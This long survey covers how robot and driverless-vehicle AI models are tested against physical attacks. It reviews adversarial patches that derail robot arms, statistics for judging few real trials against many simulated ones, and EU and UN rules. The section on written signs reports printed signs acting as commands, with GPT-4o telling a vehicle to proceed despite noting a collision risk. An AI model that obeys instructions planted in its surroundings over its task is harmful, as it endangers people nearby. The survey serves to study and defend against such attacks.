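Taowen Wang and colleagues noticed that their computed patches look like parts of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues noticed the same in theirs, and suspect that image encoders overfit to the arm because it appears in nearly every training image. *VLA-Hijack* exploits this with patches that interfere with the model's estimate of where its own arm is.

Defenders can exploit this because a robot's joint sensors can locate its arm without a camera. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares the camera image with the joint readings, mostly in LIBERO but also on a real arm. The approach should work best against attacks that imitate an arm. An attack that makes the robot misidentify the object to be picked up may not create a conflict between the image and the joint readings.

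Training on attacked images also helps, but not enough. After Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's encoder this way, their own patch still made 66% of rollouts fail, and the main attack from the 2024 study made 78% fail. Defences tend to be tested in few real trials. *CertVLA* (2026), which certifies a rollout only if every decision the policy makes passes a consistency test, repeated its real task ten times, and even ten successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of 26%.

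### Written signs read as commands

Some robots and vehicles use a general vision-language model to choose their next action. Such a model may treat words in the scene as instructions. *CHAI* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5, both from 2024. Without access to either model's internals, the researchers searched for wordings and colours that changed the models' answers.

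For a physical test, they put a small robotic vehicle behind another one, so that the right command was to stop. They printed signs telling the vehicle to go on, and fixed them to the obstacle or stood them beside it. The table gives the percentage of images for which the model gave the attacker's command, with the results for unfamiliar image files from a separate driving test:

| Model | Image files, no sign | Image files, sign | Real scene, no sign | Real scene, sign on obstacle | Real scene, sign beside it |
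|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | 81.9 | 4.3 | 87.8 | 92.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | 33.1 | 51.3 | 17.4 | 54.3 | 42.1 |

The printed signs worked about as well as the digital ones, although the scenes differed, so this isn't a paired comparison. The result makes sense because letters, unlike the fine detail of a computed patch, stay legible in poor light and from an angle. The wording mattered more than the colours.

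*CHAI* counts an attack as successful if the vehicle moves forward and collides, but its figures come from photographs taken with the vehicle's camera. They measure how often the model gave the wrong command, not how often the vehicle crashed. The test also had no blank sign for comparison, although one seems unlikely to explain a rise from 4% to 88%.

The study's closed-loop test took place in a simulator. A drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when neither had a sign. After the researchers put a sign on the debris-covered roof, the drone chose that roof in 92% of runs. These runs repeated one flight path over one pair of roofs, so the 92% may not hold elsewhere.

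In one real-scene example, GPT-4o noted that the vehicle could collide with something if it moved, but still told it to proceed because of the sign. A robot that ignored all writing would avoid this mistake, but it would also ignore a road worker's hand-held sign. *CHAI* argues that the robot must instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation. Testing that judgment is much harder than testing whether the robot can read.

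### Failed tasks and harm

Nearly all the figures for robot arms count failed tasks. In LIBERO, a rollout fails if the robot hasn't finished when time runs out. An arm that freezes, one that picks up the wrong object and one that hits somebody all score the same. Let $F$ be a failed task and $H$ some harm, such as an injury or a broken object. Then

$$P(H) = P(F)\,P(H\mid F) + P(\text{not }F)\,P(H\mid \text{not }F).$$

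The attack studies estimate only $P(F)$. Among other things, this leaves out harm during a task that succeeds, like the bowl that π0.5 dropped on the way to its plate. Failure rates can also rank attacks in the wrong order of danger. An attack that freezes the arm every time has a failure rate of 100%, but an attack with a failure rate of only 10% is far more dangerous if its failures involve swinging the arm at whoever is standing nearby.

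In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, researchers froze a real Franka arm while it was moving a slice of bread. When they put a printed patch in its view, the arm went to a position they had chosen and stayed still. It resumed the task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. Stopping is often the safest thing a robot can do, but not when it is holding something hot over a person's hand.

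Xiaofei Wang and colleagues add a measure of delay. If a task takes $T_b$ steps normally and $T_a$ under attack, with a limit of $T_{\max}$, a rollout that still succeeds scores

$$\frac{\max(0,\,T_a-T_b)}{T_{\max}+1-T_b},$$

and a failed one scores 1. A task that takes 160 steps instead of 100, with a limit of 220, scores about 0.5. This captures more than success or failure does, but a slow robot isn't necessarily a dangerous one.

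Taowen Wang and colleagues designed their main attack to cause large unexpected movements, which are more likely to hurt somebody. They describe the real arm's erratic movements as a significant risk to people, but their 43% figure doesn't separate dangerous movements from harmless ones. *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026) does describe contact. Its attack puts ordinary obstacles in the robot's way and requires no knowledge of the model. The VLA-controlled robots slowed down, drifted into the obstacle and got stuck. One obstacle reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 34%. Some of that drop would occur with any controller, because an obstacle makes the task harder even for a robot that sees it perfectly.

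To estimate harm, a tester would need to record the arm's speed near people, the force of any contact and what the arm dropped or broke. The harm would also depend on the rest of the machine. For example, a controller that limits speed and force can make a wild command harmless, even if the task still fails.

### From laboratory arms to products

The UR10e and the Franka are commercial arms, but their manufacturers did not make the models that controlled them in these experiments. The researchers chose the model, the camera's position and the task, and mostly attacked models that anybody can download. None of the experiments described here tested an attack on a robot as sold, with the company's own software and safety functions. The experiments narrow the gap between digital and physical tests of robot arms, but do almost nothing to narrow the gap between the laboratory and the field.

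Robots may be easier targets than commercial cars. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), patches computed on one policy reduced another's average success on simulated benchmark tasks from 99% to 37% in the better of two versions. Many VLA models also descend from public vision-language models, so an attacker may be able to download a close relative of the target. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) uses such a relative in its attack, and notes that all earlier attacks needed access to the target or to another VLA model.

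But the published transfer rates for hiding road signs also looked high, and most of those attacks failed on commercial cars. Attacks may fail on a commercial robot if the company has retrained the encoder, used different cameras or added a program that checks each movement. Transfer also seems harder when the attacker wants one particular action. For example, the patches that redirect a robot to another object worked in at most 12% of cases on other variants of the model InstructVLA.

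A customer could run a useful first test without access to the software. The test would compare enough rollouts with a printed patch or a sphere, with a plain copy of the same size, and with neither. It might miss a stronger attack, but it would measure the product itself rather than related research systems.

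## Estimating real performance from many simulated and a few real trials

A customer who tests a robot with a printed patch must decide how many trials are enough, and published tests often use very few. In the study of commercial cars, most attacks failed in all three drives past the sign. Three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 71%.

That limit comes from the Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains every true rate that wouldn't make the observed result too unlikely. If an attack never succeeds in $n$ independent runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate $p$ at which this would happen only 2.5% of the time:

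$$(1-p)^n = 0.025, \qquad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

Five runs without a success give an upper limit of 52% on the true success rate, and ten give 31%. Perfect scores are just as uncertain. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that a robot that succeeds in 20 of 20 rollouts may have a true success rate as low as 83.2%.

The usual standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is useless in these cases because it is zero whenever the observed rate $\hat p$ is 0% or 100%. *Mulligan* (2026) therefore uses the Wilson interval. *HAF-VLA* (2026) also uses it for its ten real rollouts per task, where a success rate of 0% has a 95% interval from 0% to 28%, and a rate of 30% has one from 11% to 60%.

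According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), it takes about 100 real rollouts to measure one success rate to within ten points. Comparing policies takes more, and *Physical AI* gives a figure of about 356 rollouts per policy to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that most robotics papers use fewer than 15 rollouts per task.

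Testers can learn more from each trial by grading progress instead of recording only success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which this cut the number of trials needed to establish a difference from 80 to 18. But someone usually still has to put the objects back after each physical trial, which a simulator does automatically.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

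Pooling 1,000 simulated rollouts with 50 real ones would give a precise estimate that keeps nearly all of the simulator's bias. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that uses the real rollouts to measure that bias. SureSim applies prediction-powered inference, which was developed to combine a few careful measurements with many easily obtained predictions (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023, *Prediction-Powered Inference*).

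The tester draws $n+N$ situations at random from the range that the estimate should cover, such as different objects in different positions. They build a copy of each in the simulator and run the policy in every copy. Then they pick $n$ of the situations at random and run the policy there on the real robot as well. Let $Y_i$ be the real score in situation $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated score in its copy, both between 0 and 1. The estimate of the average real score is

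$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the average simulated score. The second, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, is the average difference between real and simulated scores in the paired trials. If the simulator overstates scores by 16 points on average, the rectifier subtracts those 16 points. The estimate is therefore right on average, however biased the simulator is. SureSim also measures the correction separately for each policy, so it can handle a bias that changes direction, like GSWorld's.

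An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one test. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N},$$

where $\sigma^2_{Y-f}$ is the variance of the paired differences and $\sigma^2_f$ that of the simulated scores. Real trials alone have a variance of $\sigma^2_Y/n$. More simulation shrinks only the term with $N$, which is usually small already. So simulation can help only if the differences between paired scores vary less than the real scores themselves.

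### SureSim on a real arm

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. A program turned a single photograph of each object into a 3D model for the simulator. For the additional simulated trials, they took more than 2,100 objects from an existing collection.

The evaluation covered two policies. One had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and was tested to see how well it would handle other objects. The other was π0, retrained to put seven kinds of object into a box. Both could earn partial credit, for instance by grasping an object, even if they then failed to let go of it over the box.

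With 60 paired trials and 700 additional simulated ones, the 90% interval for the tomato policy was 0.16 wide. The same 60 real trials gave a width of 0.187 without the simulator. To match SureSim with real trials alone, a tester would need roughly 80, so the method saves over 25% of them. For π0, it saved over 20% when the objects could start in any of four positions, but nothing when the team left out one of the four:

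| Policy | Correlation of paired scores | Mean real score | Mean simulated score | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| π0, three positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.932 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

In the last row, the simulator's average is only 5 points off, yet using it would make the estimate worse. The robot almost always succeeded from these three positions, so the real scores had little variation for a simulator to predict. The fourth position was harder both in simulation and in reality, and most of the correlation of 0.59 probably came from the difference between it and the other three. A very reliable robot's scores would also hardly vary, which limits the method's use for showing that failures are rare.

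For the tomato policy, the variance of the differences is about half that of the real scores, so by the formula the simulator should save nearly half of the real trials. It saves only a quarter, probably because SureSim provides a stronger guarantee. Its intervals are valid for any number of trials, not just approximately valid for large samples.

That guarantee depends on drawing all the situations from the same range, which the experiment only approximated. In the simulator, π0 scored 0.820 on copies of the real objects but 0.772 on the additional ones. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.825. If the additional objects are harder, 0.78 may be a fair estimate for them, but nobody tested them on the real arm. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that no large library of real objects with matching 3D models exists.

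They also couldn't check on the real arm whether the intervals contain the true average as often as they should, because nobody knows the true average. The intervals did so in tests on artificial data and in tests that treated one simulator as reality. In the same tests, the control-variate method of *Sim2Val* (2025) sometimes gave narrower intervals that missed the true value too often. *Sim2Val* reports large savings on self-driving cars and four-legged robots. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) has since adopted the prediction-powered estimator for tasks that need fine movements.

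### Agreement trial by trial

In an invented example, a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated rollouts. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 39 times in simulation (78%) and 31 times in reality (62%). The paired trials therefore lower the estimate of real performance by 16 percentage points, to $0.80 + (0.62 - 0.78) = 0.64$.

These averages leave open which trials failed. In the table, all three rows have the same averages and the same estimate of 64%. The last column gives the number of real trials that would be equally precise without a simulator:

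| Failed only in reality | Failed only in simulation | Correlation | Standard error | Equivalent real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.053 | 83 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.067 | 53 |
| 15 | 7 | −0.02 | 0.092 | 28 |

The 50 real trials alone have a standard error of 0.069. If every trial that fails in simulation also fails in reality, the simulator adds the equivalent of 33 real trials. If 10 trials fail only in reality and 2 fail only in simulation, it adds the equivalent of 3, which hardly justifies building it. If failures in simulation and reality are unrelated, the correction loses almost half of the information in the real trials.

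An identity given in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains the pattern:

$$\sigma^2_{Y-f} = \sigma^2_Y + \sigma^2_f - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f).$$

Even with unlimited simulation, the simulator helps only if the covariance between real and simulated scores exceeds half the variance of the simulated scores, $\sigma^2_f$. When real and simulated scores have equal variance, their correlation must exceed 0.5.

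SureSim needs simulated and real results to correlate across individual attempts by the same policy, but developers of simulators usually report the correlation between policies' average scores. PolaRiS's average of 0.9 is one example. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports strong agreement between 250 real runs and 5,000 simulated ones, but across the averages of four versions of a policy. A simulator could rank policies perfectly, and so be useful for choosing one, yet be of little use to SureSim because it predicts which attempts of a given policy will fail no better than chance. For ranking, *AnyRank* (2026) can use simulated results as a starting guess that real trials may overturn, and it gives more real trials to policies that are hard to tell apart. It needed up to 50% fewer real trials than other statistically rigorous methods.

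It is hard to get single trials to agree because even a real robot can succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same start. Badithela and colleagues reduced this noise by running the policy in simulation from 20 positions close to each real starting position and averaging the scores.

A tester can also limit the damage from a bad simulator by giving it less weight. In a variant called PPI++, the estimate is

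$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} f_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right).$$

With $\lambda=0$ the estimator does not use the simulator, and with $\lambda=1$ it is the ordinary estimate. The best $\lambda$ is close to $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)/\sigma^2_f$. In the middle row of the table, the best $\lambda$ is a little over one half, and using it would lower the standard error from 0.067 to 0.061.

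The PPI++ paper says the method always improves on using the real data alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only for large samples. The tester has to estimate the weight $\lambda$ from the same few real trials, and a bad estimate adds error. For normally distributed scores, the method helps only if the correlation between simulated and real scores is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.14 for 50 real trials but 0.35 for ten. The threshold is different when trials are scored only as success or failure, but the difficulty is the same. The tester most needs the simulator when real trials are few, which is also when there is the least evidence about whether to trust it. Even with 50 pairs and a measured correlation of 0.48, the true correlation could be anywhere between roughly 0.2 and 0.7.

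### Predicting failures from edited images

Simulators take a lot of work to build. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a method developed at Google DeepMind that doesn't need one. It starts with ordinary photographs that the robot's cameras take at the beginning of a task. An image generator follows written instructions to edit them, for example by adding a person next to the table. A vision-language model then picks the best of four attempts or rejects them all.

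The method then measures how unfamiliar each edited image is to the policy. It compares the policy's embedding of the image with its embeddings of normal images, and takes the average distance to the few closest ones. An image counts as an anomaly if this distance is above a threshold. Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold so that the share of anomalies among normal images equals the robot's normal failure rate. If the robot fails 35% of the time in normal conditions, about 35% of normal images count as anomalies. For a changed condition $c$, the prediction is

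$$\text{predicted success rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{edited images for } c \text{ that count as anomalies}}{\text{all edited images for } c}.$$

The researchers tested RoboART's predictions in more than 500 real trials with two grasping policies that both succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions. The twelve changed conditions were three colours of light, three colours of table surface, four distracting objects, a person close to the table and a different table height. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would reduce success far more than the person would, though people might well have guessed the opposite because the training data included objects in many positions.

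Over the twelve conditions, the predicted success rates were wrong by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other. With 20 real trials per condition, chance alone would make even perfect predictions look wrong by at most 0.09 on average. Majumdar and colleagues describe the errors as roughly the noise to expect from about 20 trials, which is fair for the 0.10 but generous for the 0.19. The predictions ranked the conditions fairly well, with Spearman correlations of 0.8 and 0.7.

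One of the team's own checks suggests that how unfamiliar an image is has only a loose relationship to failure. When they used real photographs of the changed conditions instead of edited ones, the average errors were 0.20 and 0.21. They note that they had only about 20 photographs per condition, compared with 100 edited images. But chance variation in both the photographs and the trials would explain an average error of only about 0.13.

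RoboART also can't predict the effect of anything that doesn't show in the image, such as a heavier object. Its lighting edits leave shadows unchanged, and it edits the overhead and wrist camera images separately, so the two views of an object don't always match. Unlike SureSim, RoboART doesn't use real trials to correct its predictions. A tester could add this correction, because prediction-powered inference works with predictions from any source.

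Developers can use even rough predictions to decide where to collect more training data. The team recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where RoboART predicted one policy would perform worst, then retrained that policy. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions. It also rose in other colours of light and background for which the team had recorded no new demonstrations.

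### Average cases and chosen cases

SureSim estimates average performance over the situations that the tester draws from. If those are all toy vegetables on a tidy table, a valid 90% interval applies only to that setting. RoboART similarly covers only the changes that someone thinks to describe to the image generator. To apply either result to the field, a tester has to assume that the sampled or edited cases represent it. If the field has a different but known mix of situations, the tester can correct for this by giving more weight to the situations that are more common there. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some shifts of this kind.

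No such weights exist for an attacker who searches for the worst case, and random trials will probably miss the failures the attacker finds. If a robot always fails when a cup stands in one spot, and the cup is there in one situation in 1,000, 50 random trials have only about a 5% chance of including that situation.

The correction may also be wrong under attack. Paired trials without a patch measure the simulator's error on ordinary scenes, but a patch can create a different error, like the one at steep angles in the AdvScene experiment, which no number of those trials would have revealed. RoboART has a similar gap because its image generator can draw a colourful patch but not one computed to mislead the policy being tested.

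Researchers can sometimes choose which trials to run and still estimate an average. Liao and colleagues let a statistical model pick each real trial where it expected to learn the most about a policy's scores over a fixed set of conditions. These conditions combined positions on an 11-by-11 grid with three table heights and three camera positions. In a study with 2,331 real trials, this typically saved 20 to 40 out of 100 trials compared with picking at random. It works because the model estimates scores for the untested conditions, including the easy ones. It can also reveal where the robot tends to fail, but only within this set of conditions, which includes no patches.

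### Searching in simulation and confirming on the robot

Prediction-powered inference can estimate how often the robot fails under one fixed attack, but it can't find the attacker's best option. The tester can first search for damaging patches in the simulator and print the best one, then draw lighting and object positions at random and run paired trials with the patch in place.

These trials have to be new. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 patches in 20 simulated rollouts each, and every patch has a true failure rate of 30%. By chance alone, the patch that causes the most failures will probably make the robot fail in at least 13 of its 20 rollouts (65%). Searching in simulation also tends to select patches that exploit the simulator's errors. New trials on the real robot avoid both sources of bias.

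Confirming a strong attack takes few trials. If the robot fails in 9 of 10 real rollouts with the patch, the lower end of the 95% interval for its failure rate is 55%. The same lower limit applies to the worst-case failure rate, since the worst attack is at least as effective as this patch. If the tester tried ten patches on the real robot and reports only the best, correcting for that selection lowers the limit to about 42%. The tester also needs trials with a plain card for comparison. If a search finds no successful attack, that doesn't set an upper limit on the worst-case failure rate.

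*Occluding the Solution Space* used a search of this kind to choose where to place obstacles in front of a real Rokae arm. The search ran on a digital model built from the robot's camera data, and the researchers then mounted boxes at the positions it found. With one box, the arm could still reach its goal by an awkward path. The paper reports that the real results closely matched the simulated ones, including cases in which boxes blocked the way completely.

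*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search in simulation for changes that make a small wheeled robot fail at navigation. The researchers then tried a selection of the changes on the real robot. Of those that had caused a failure in simulation, 95% also caused one in reality. All but three did so, which implies 58 out of 61 and a 95% interval from about 86% to 99%. The simulator is therefore a good way to choose which changes to try on the robot.

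The 95% doesn't include real failures that the simulator missed. Those matter for attacks, since some printed patches did better than their digital versions. A tester should therefore also try a random sample of the patches that didn't work in simulation, to estimate how often the simulator misses a real failure. If none of 20 such patches works on the robot, up to 17% of the patches the simulator rejected could still work.

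## What a safety claim about a deployed machine can rest on

Companies and regulators rarely care about a test result for its own sake. They want to know whether the machine is safe to use, and the reasoning that gets them from one to the other runs as follows:

1. A safety claim concerns harm in use, such as injuries per million hours of operation.
2. The evidence for it is a test, under conditions that somebody chose.
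3. The evidence supports the claim only if results in the test predict results in use.
4. Research on physical attacks shows that such predictions can fail in either direction.
5. A safety claim therefore needs separate evidence that its test predicts use.

Safety is, mostly by definition, about how a machine behaves in use. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving driverless vehicles in the EU, defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A company can instead make a narrower claim that doesn't depend on use. "The robot completed 480 of 500 simulated rollouts" stays true whatever happens in a customer's building, but the customer can't learn from it whether people can safely work beside the robot.

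The step to the conclusion is easier to dispute. Some predictions fail, but that doesn't mean a particular one does, and a sceptic could raise the same doubt about any product test. A test needs more evidence behind it when the conditions of use are harder to reproduce and when similar tests have done worse. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, contrasts driverless cars with curtain air bags. Engineers can define an air bag's working conditions and recreate them in a laboratory, but they can't do this for everything a car may meet on public roads. Attack tests also have a poor record, since published success rates didn't even predict which sign-hiding attacks would work on commercial cars.

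The argument doesn't show that any machine is unsafe. It places the burden of proof on whoever relies on the score.

### Pessimistic tests

A defender of laboratory tests could reply that they overestimate the risk. The attacker in the laboratory often knows the whole network, stands close to the camera and has good light, so a machine that withstands these attacks should also withstand attacks on the street.

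The reply is correct under two conditions. Write $A_{\text{use}}$ for the attacks that people could carry out in use and $A_{\text{test}}$ for those that the test allows. If every attack in $A_{\text{use}}$ also belongs to $A_{\text{test}}$, then, with everything else equal,

$$\max_{a\in A_{\text{use}}} P(\text{error}\mid a) \;\le\; \max_{a\in A_{\text{test}}} P(\text{error}\mid a).$$

The tester must also be able to calculate the right side or prove an upper limit for it. If that value or limit is low, the error rate on the left is also guaranteed to be low.

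Most attack tests meet neither condition. The classifiers that Wu and colleagues hardened against faint changes still misread stop signs with stickers, because the hardening did not cover stickers. A search for attacks also does not establish an upper limit on the error rate.

Overestimating error rates in the tested conditions also can't make up for leaving a condition out. In the invented stop-sign example, clear views, low sun and stickers caused 9.5, 19.6 and 8.0 harms per million approaches, or about 37 in total. Suppose a test doubles the true error rate for clear views and for stickers but omits low sun. Its estimate is 35 harms per million, slightly below the true total, even though it overestimates the harm in every condition it includes.

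### Rankings

The objection that a correct ranking is enough succeeds when a buyer only has to choose between two robots.

A test that ranks machines by safety can also give some support to a safety claim when one of the machines has a long record in use. Suppose a warehouse has used robot A for years with an acceptable injury rate. If there is good evidence that a test predicts the order of injury rates, and the test ranks robot B as safer than A, the warehouse can reasonably conclude that B is acceptable too, although nobody has measured B's injury rate. The EU defines unreasonable risk by a comparison of this kind, with a human driver in place of robot A.

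But A's record covers only the threats A has been exposed to. If B is built on a public vision-language model and A isn't, attackers can study a model closely related to B, and B may have a weakness that the ranking test didn't cover. Comparing a car with human drivers is even harder. Stickers computed to fool a network don't make people misread a sign, so a test that includes them doesn't measure cars and people on the same scale.

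A ranking from digital tests also needs evidence that it holds in the physical world. Printing reversed the ranking of Kurakin and colleagues' two attacks, and the ranking of VLA models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, didn't match their ranking by success on real robot arms.

### Better simulators

Some simulators already predict physical results well. In the AdvScene experiment, the three-dimensional model predicted the printed patch's average success rate to within one percentage point. If simulators keep improving, the separate evidence may seem unnecessary.

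Better simulators reduce the number of real trials a tester needs. If simulated and real scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 across paired trials, SureSim's correction with unlimited simulations makes each real trial as informative as about five without simulation. But the tester needs real trials to measure that correlation, and a new policy, camera or kind of object could change it.

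A good average can also hide errors in particular conditions, as it did in AdvScene for distances over three metres. Even a perfect simulator wouldn't measure how often conditions such as glare or a blocked camera occur at a real site.

### From road signs to robots

The last objection, that findings about road-sign detectors don't apply to robots, is right as far as the numbers go. Most sign-hiding attacks failed on commercial cars, but in two experiments on real robot arms, the attack worked as well or almost as well as in simulation. Anyone who predicted the robot-arm results from the car results would have badly underestimated the danger.

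But the argument depends only on the finding that tests can mispredict, not on the numbers, and research on robots has found this too. GSWorld, for example, underestimated the performance of policies trained on real data and overestimated that of policies trained in simulation. The contrast between cars and robot arms also supports the conclusion, because it means that evidence from one kind of machine can't replace evidence from another. This applies between robots as well, since one that drives around a warehouse has a less steady view of a patch than an arm bolted to a bench.

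### Millions of miles without a death

If tests are hard to trust, a company could count harm directly instead of predicting it. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel before such a count could support a safety claim.

Suppose that a car has the same probability $F$ of causing a death in every mile, independently of the other miles. The probability of driving $n$ miles without a death is $(1-F)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $F$, the company needs a distance so long that a car with rate $F$ would get through it without a death only 5% of the time:

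$$(1-F)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)}.$$

In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so $F = 1.09\times10^{-8}$. For such a small $F$, $\ln(1-F)$ is almost exactly $-F$, which gives

$$n \approx \frac{2.996}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles.

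This is a minimum, because it assumes that no death occurs. By the same formula, a car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing the distance without a death, and a car ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. With $x$ deaths, the 95% interval extends about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the estimate to either side. To narrow this to 20%, the company would have to observe 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

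Less serious harm is easier to measure because it is more common. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula gives 3.9 million miles, which the 100 cars would cover in about two months.

The assumed fleet of 100 cars now looks small. A contributor to a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in just over five months. But the cars in a fleet that size would probably already be on sale, so their mileage would come too late to inform the decision to sell them. Companies also keep changing the software, and miles driven with an old version are good evidence about a new one only if the changes didn't affect safety. A change in a new release caused the fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall.

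Mileage provides even less information about attacks. Let $q$ be the share of miles on which somebody attacks the car, $h_0$ the deaths per mile without an attack and $h_1$ the deaths per mile with one. The overall rate is

$$h = (1-q)\,h_0 + q\,h_1.$$

If nobody has attacked the fleet, $q$ is zero and the record, however long, contains no information about $h_1$, the death rate under attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $h_0$, the rate without an attack, is one death per 100 million miles and $h_1$ is one per 1,000 miles. Before any attack, the fleet looks about as safe as human drivers. Then somebody publishes an attack, others copy it, and it affects one mile in 10,000. The death rate rises to 11 per 100 million miles, although the cars have not changed.

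A few attacks in the record would help only a little. If one mile in a million had involved an attack, 275 million miles would include 275 such miles. With no deaths on any of them, the upper limit on $h_1$ would be about 1.1% per mile. A tester could learn as much from 275 well-designed trials on a track, without waiting for an attacker.

Field experience can provide a check on the tests. It also shows how often the machine meets ordinary conditions such as low sun, and reveals conditions that nobody had thought of.

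### What the EU's AI Act requires

In *Article 15*, the EU AI Act requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Because the requirement covers the system's use, a good score on the day of the test isn't enough to meet it.

The Act's text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also covers adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them. The Act puts this duty under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" to mean resistance to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A provider could therefore report a high robustness score, in the Act's sense, without having tested any attack.

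The EU AI Act sets no pass mark and no method of measurement. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and Nolte and colleagues intend their analysis of shortcomings in these provisions, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, to contribute to that work. Providers must declare a system's accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. A declared figure would be more useful with evidence that it holds outside the test.

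The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have separate rules.

### Rules for driverless vehicles

Those separate rules cover test validity in much more detail. As originally worded, before the EU amended it, the 2022 regulation lets a manufacturer use simulations, test tracks and public roads, but approval can't rest on simulation alone. The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, such as one with a pedestrian crossing the lane. These tests include different speed-limit signs but no altered ones, although the authority can ask for additional scenarios.

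A manufacturer that uses a simulator must justify the tolerance it allows between simulated and real results. It must then show that the simulator meets that tolerance, estimate the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins where needed. The regulation gives no figure for the tolerance, so a manufacturer could set a lax one and still comply on paper. The authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests.

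One especially demanding requirement is that the manufacturer check the simulator in enough scenarios to show that it will perform the same way in scenarios outside the checked range. More checks of the same kind can't show that, so the choice of scenarios matters at least as much as their number.

The regulation also requires the manufacturer to report safety-relevant events per hour or per kilometre every year after approval. The manufacturer must show no inconsistency between these events and the safety performance assessed before the vehicle came to market. This comes close to testing predictive validity, and few research papers do as much. Its main weaknesses are that the manufacturer assembles the evidence and that the reports can cover only events that have happened.

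On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in a UN regulation (number 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) and a parallel global technical regulation. Both are needed because some countries approve vehicles before sale, while others, such as the United States, rely on manufacturers to certify their own.

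UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, and that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. The January draft required manufacturers to demonstrate the credibility of track and real-world tests as well as simulators, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. That is sensible, because a physical test can mislead too, as the slow drives on the parking roof may have done. A June proposal to amend the technical regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make manufacturers document each simulator's scope and limitations. The UN's regulation on driver assistance, which EUR-Lex publishes, covers cars whose drivers remain responsible, and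 it also has an annex on the credibility of simulators.

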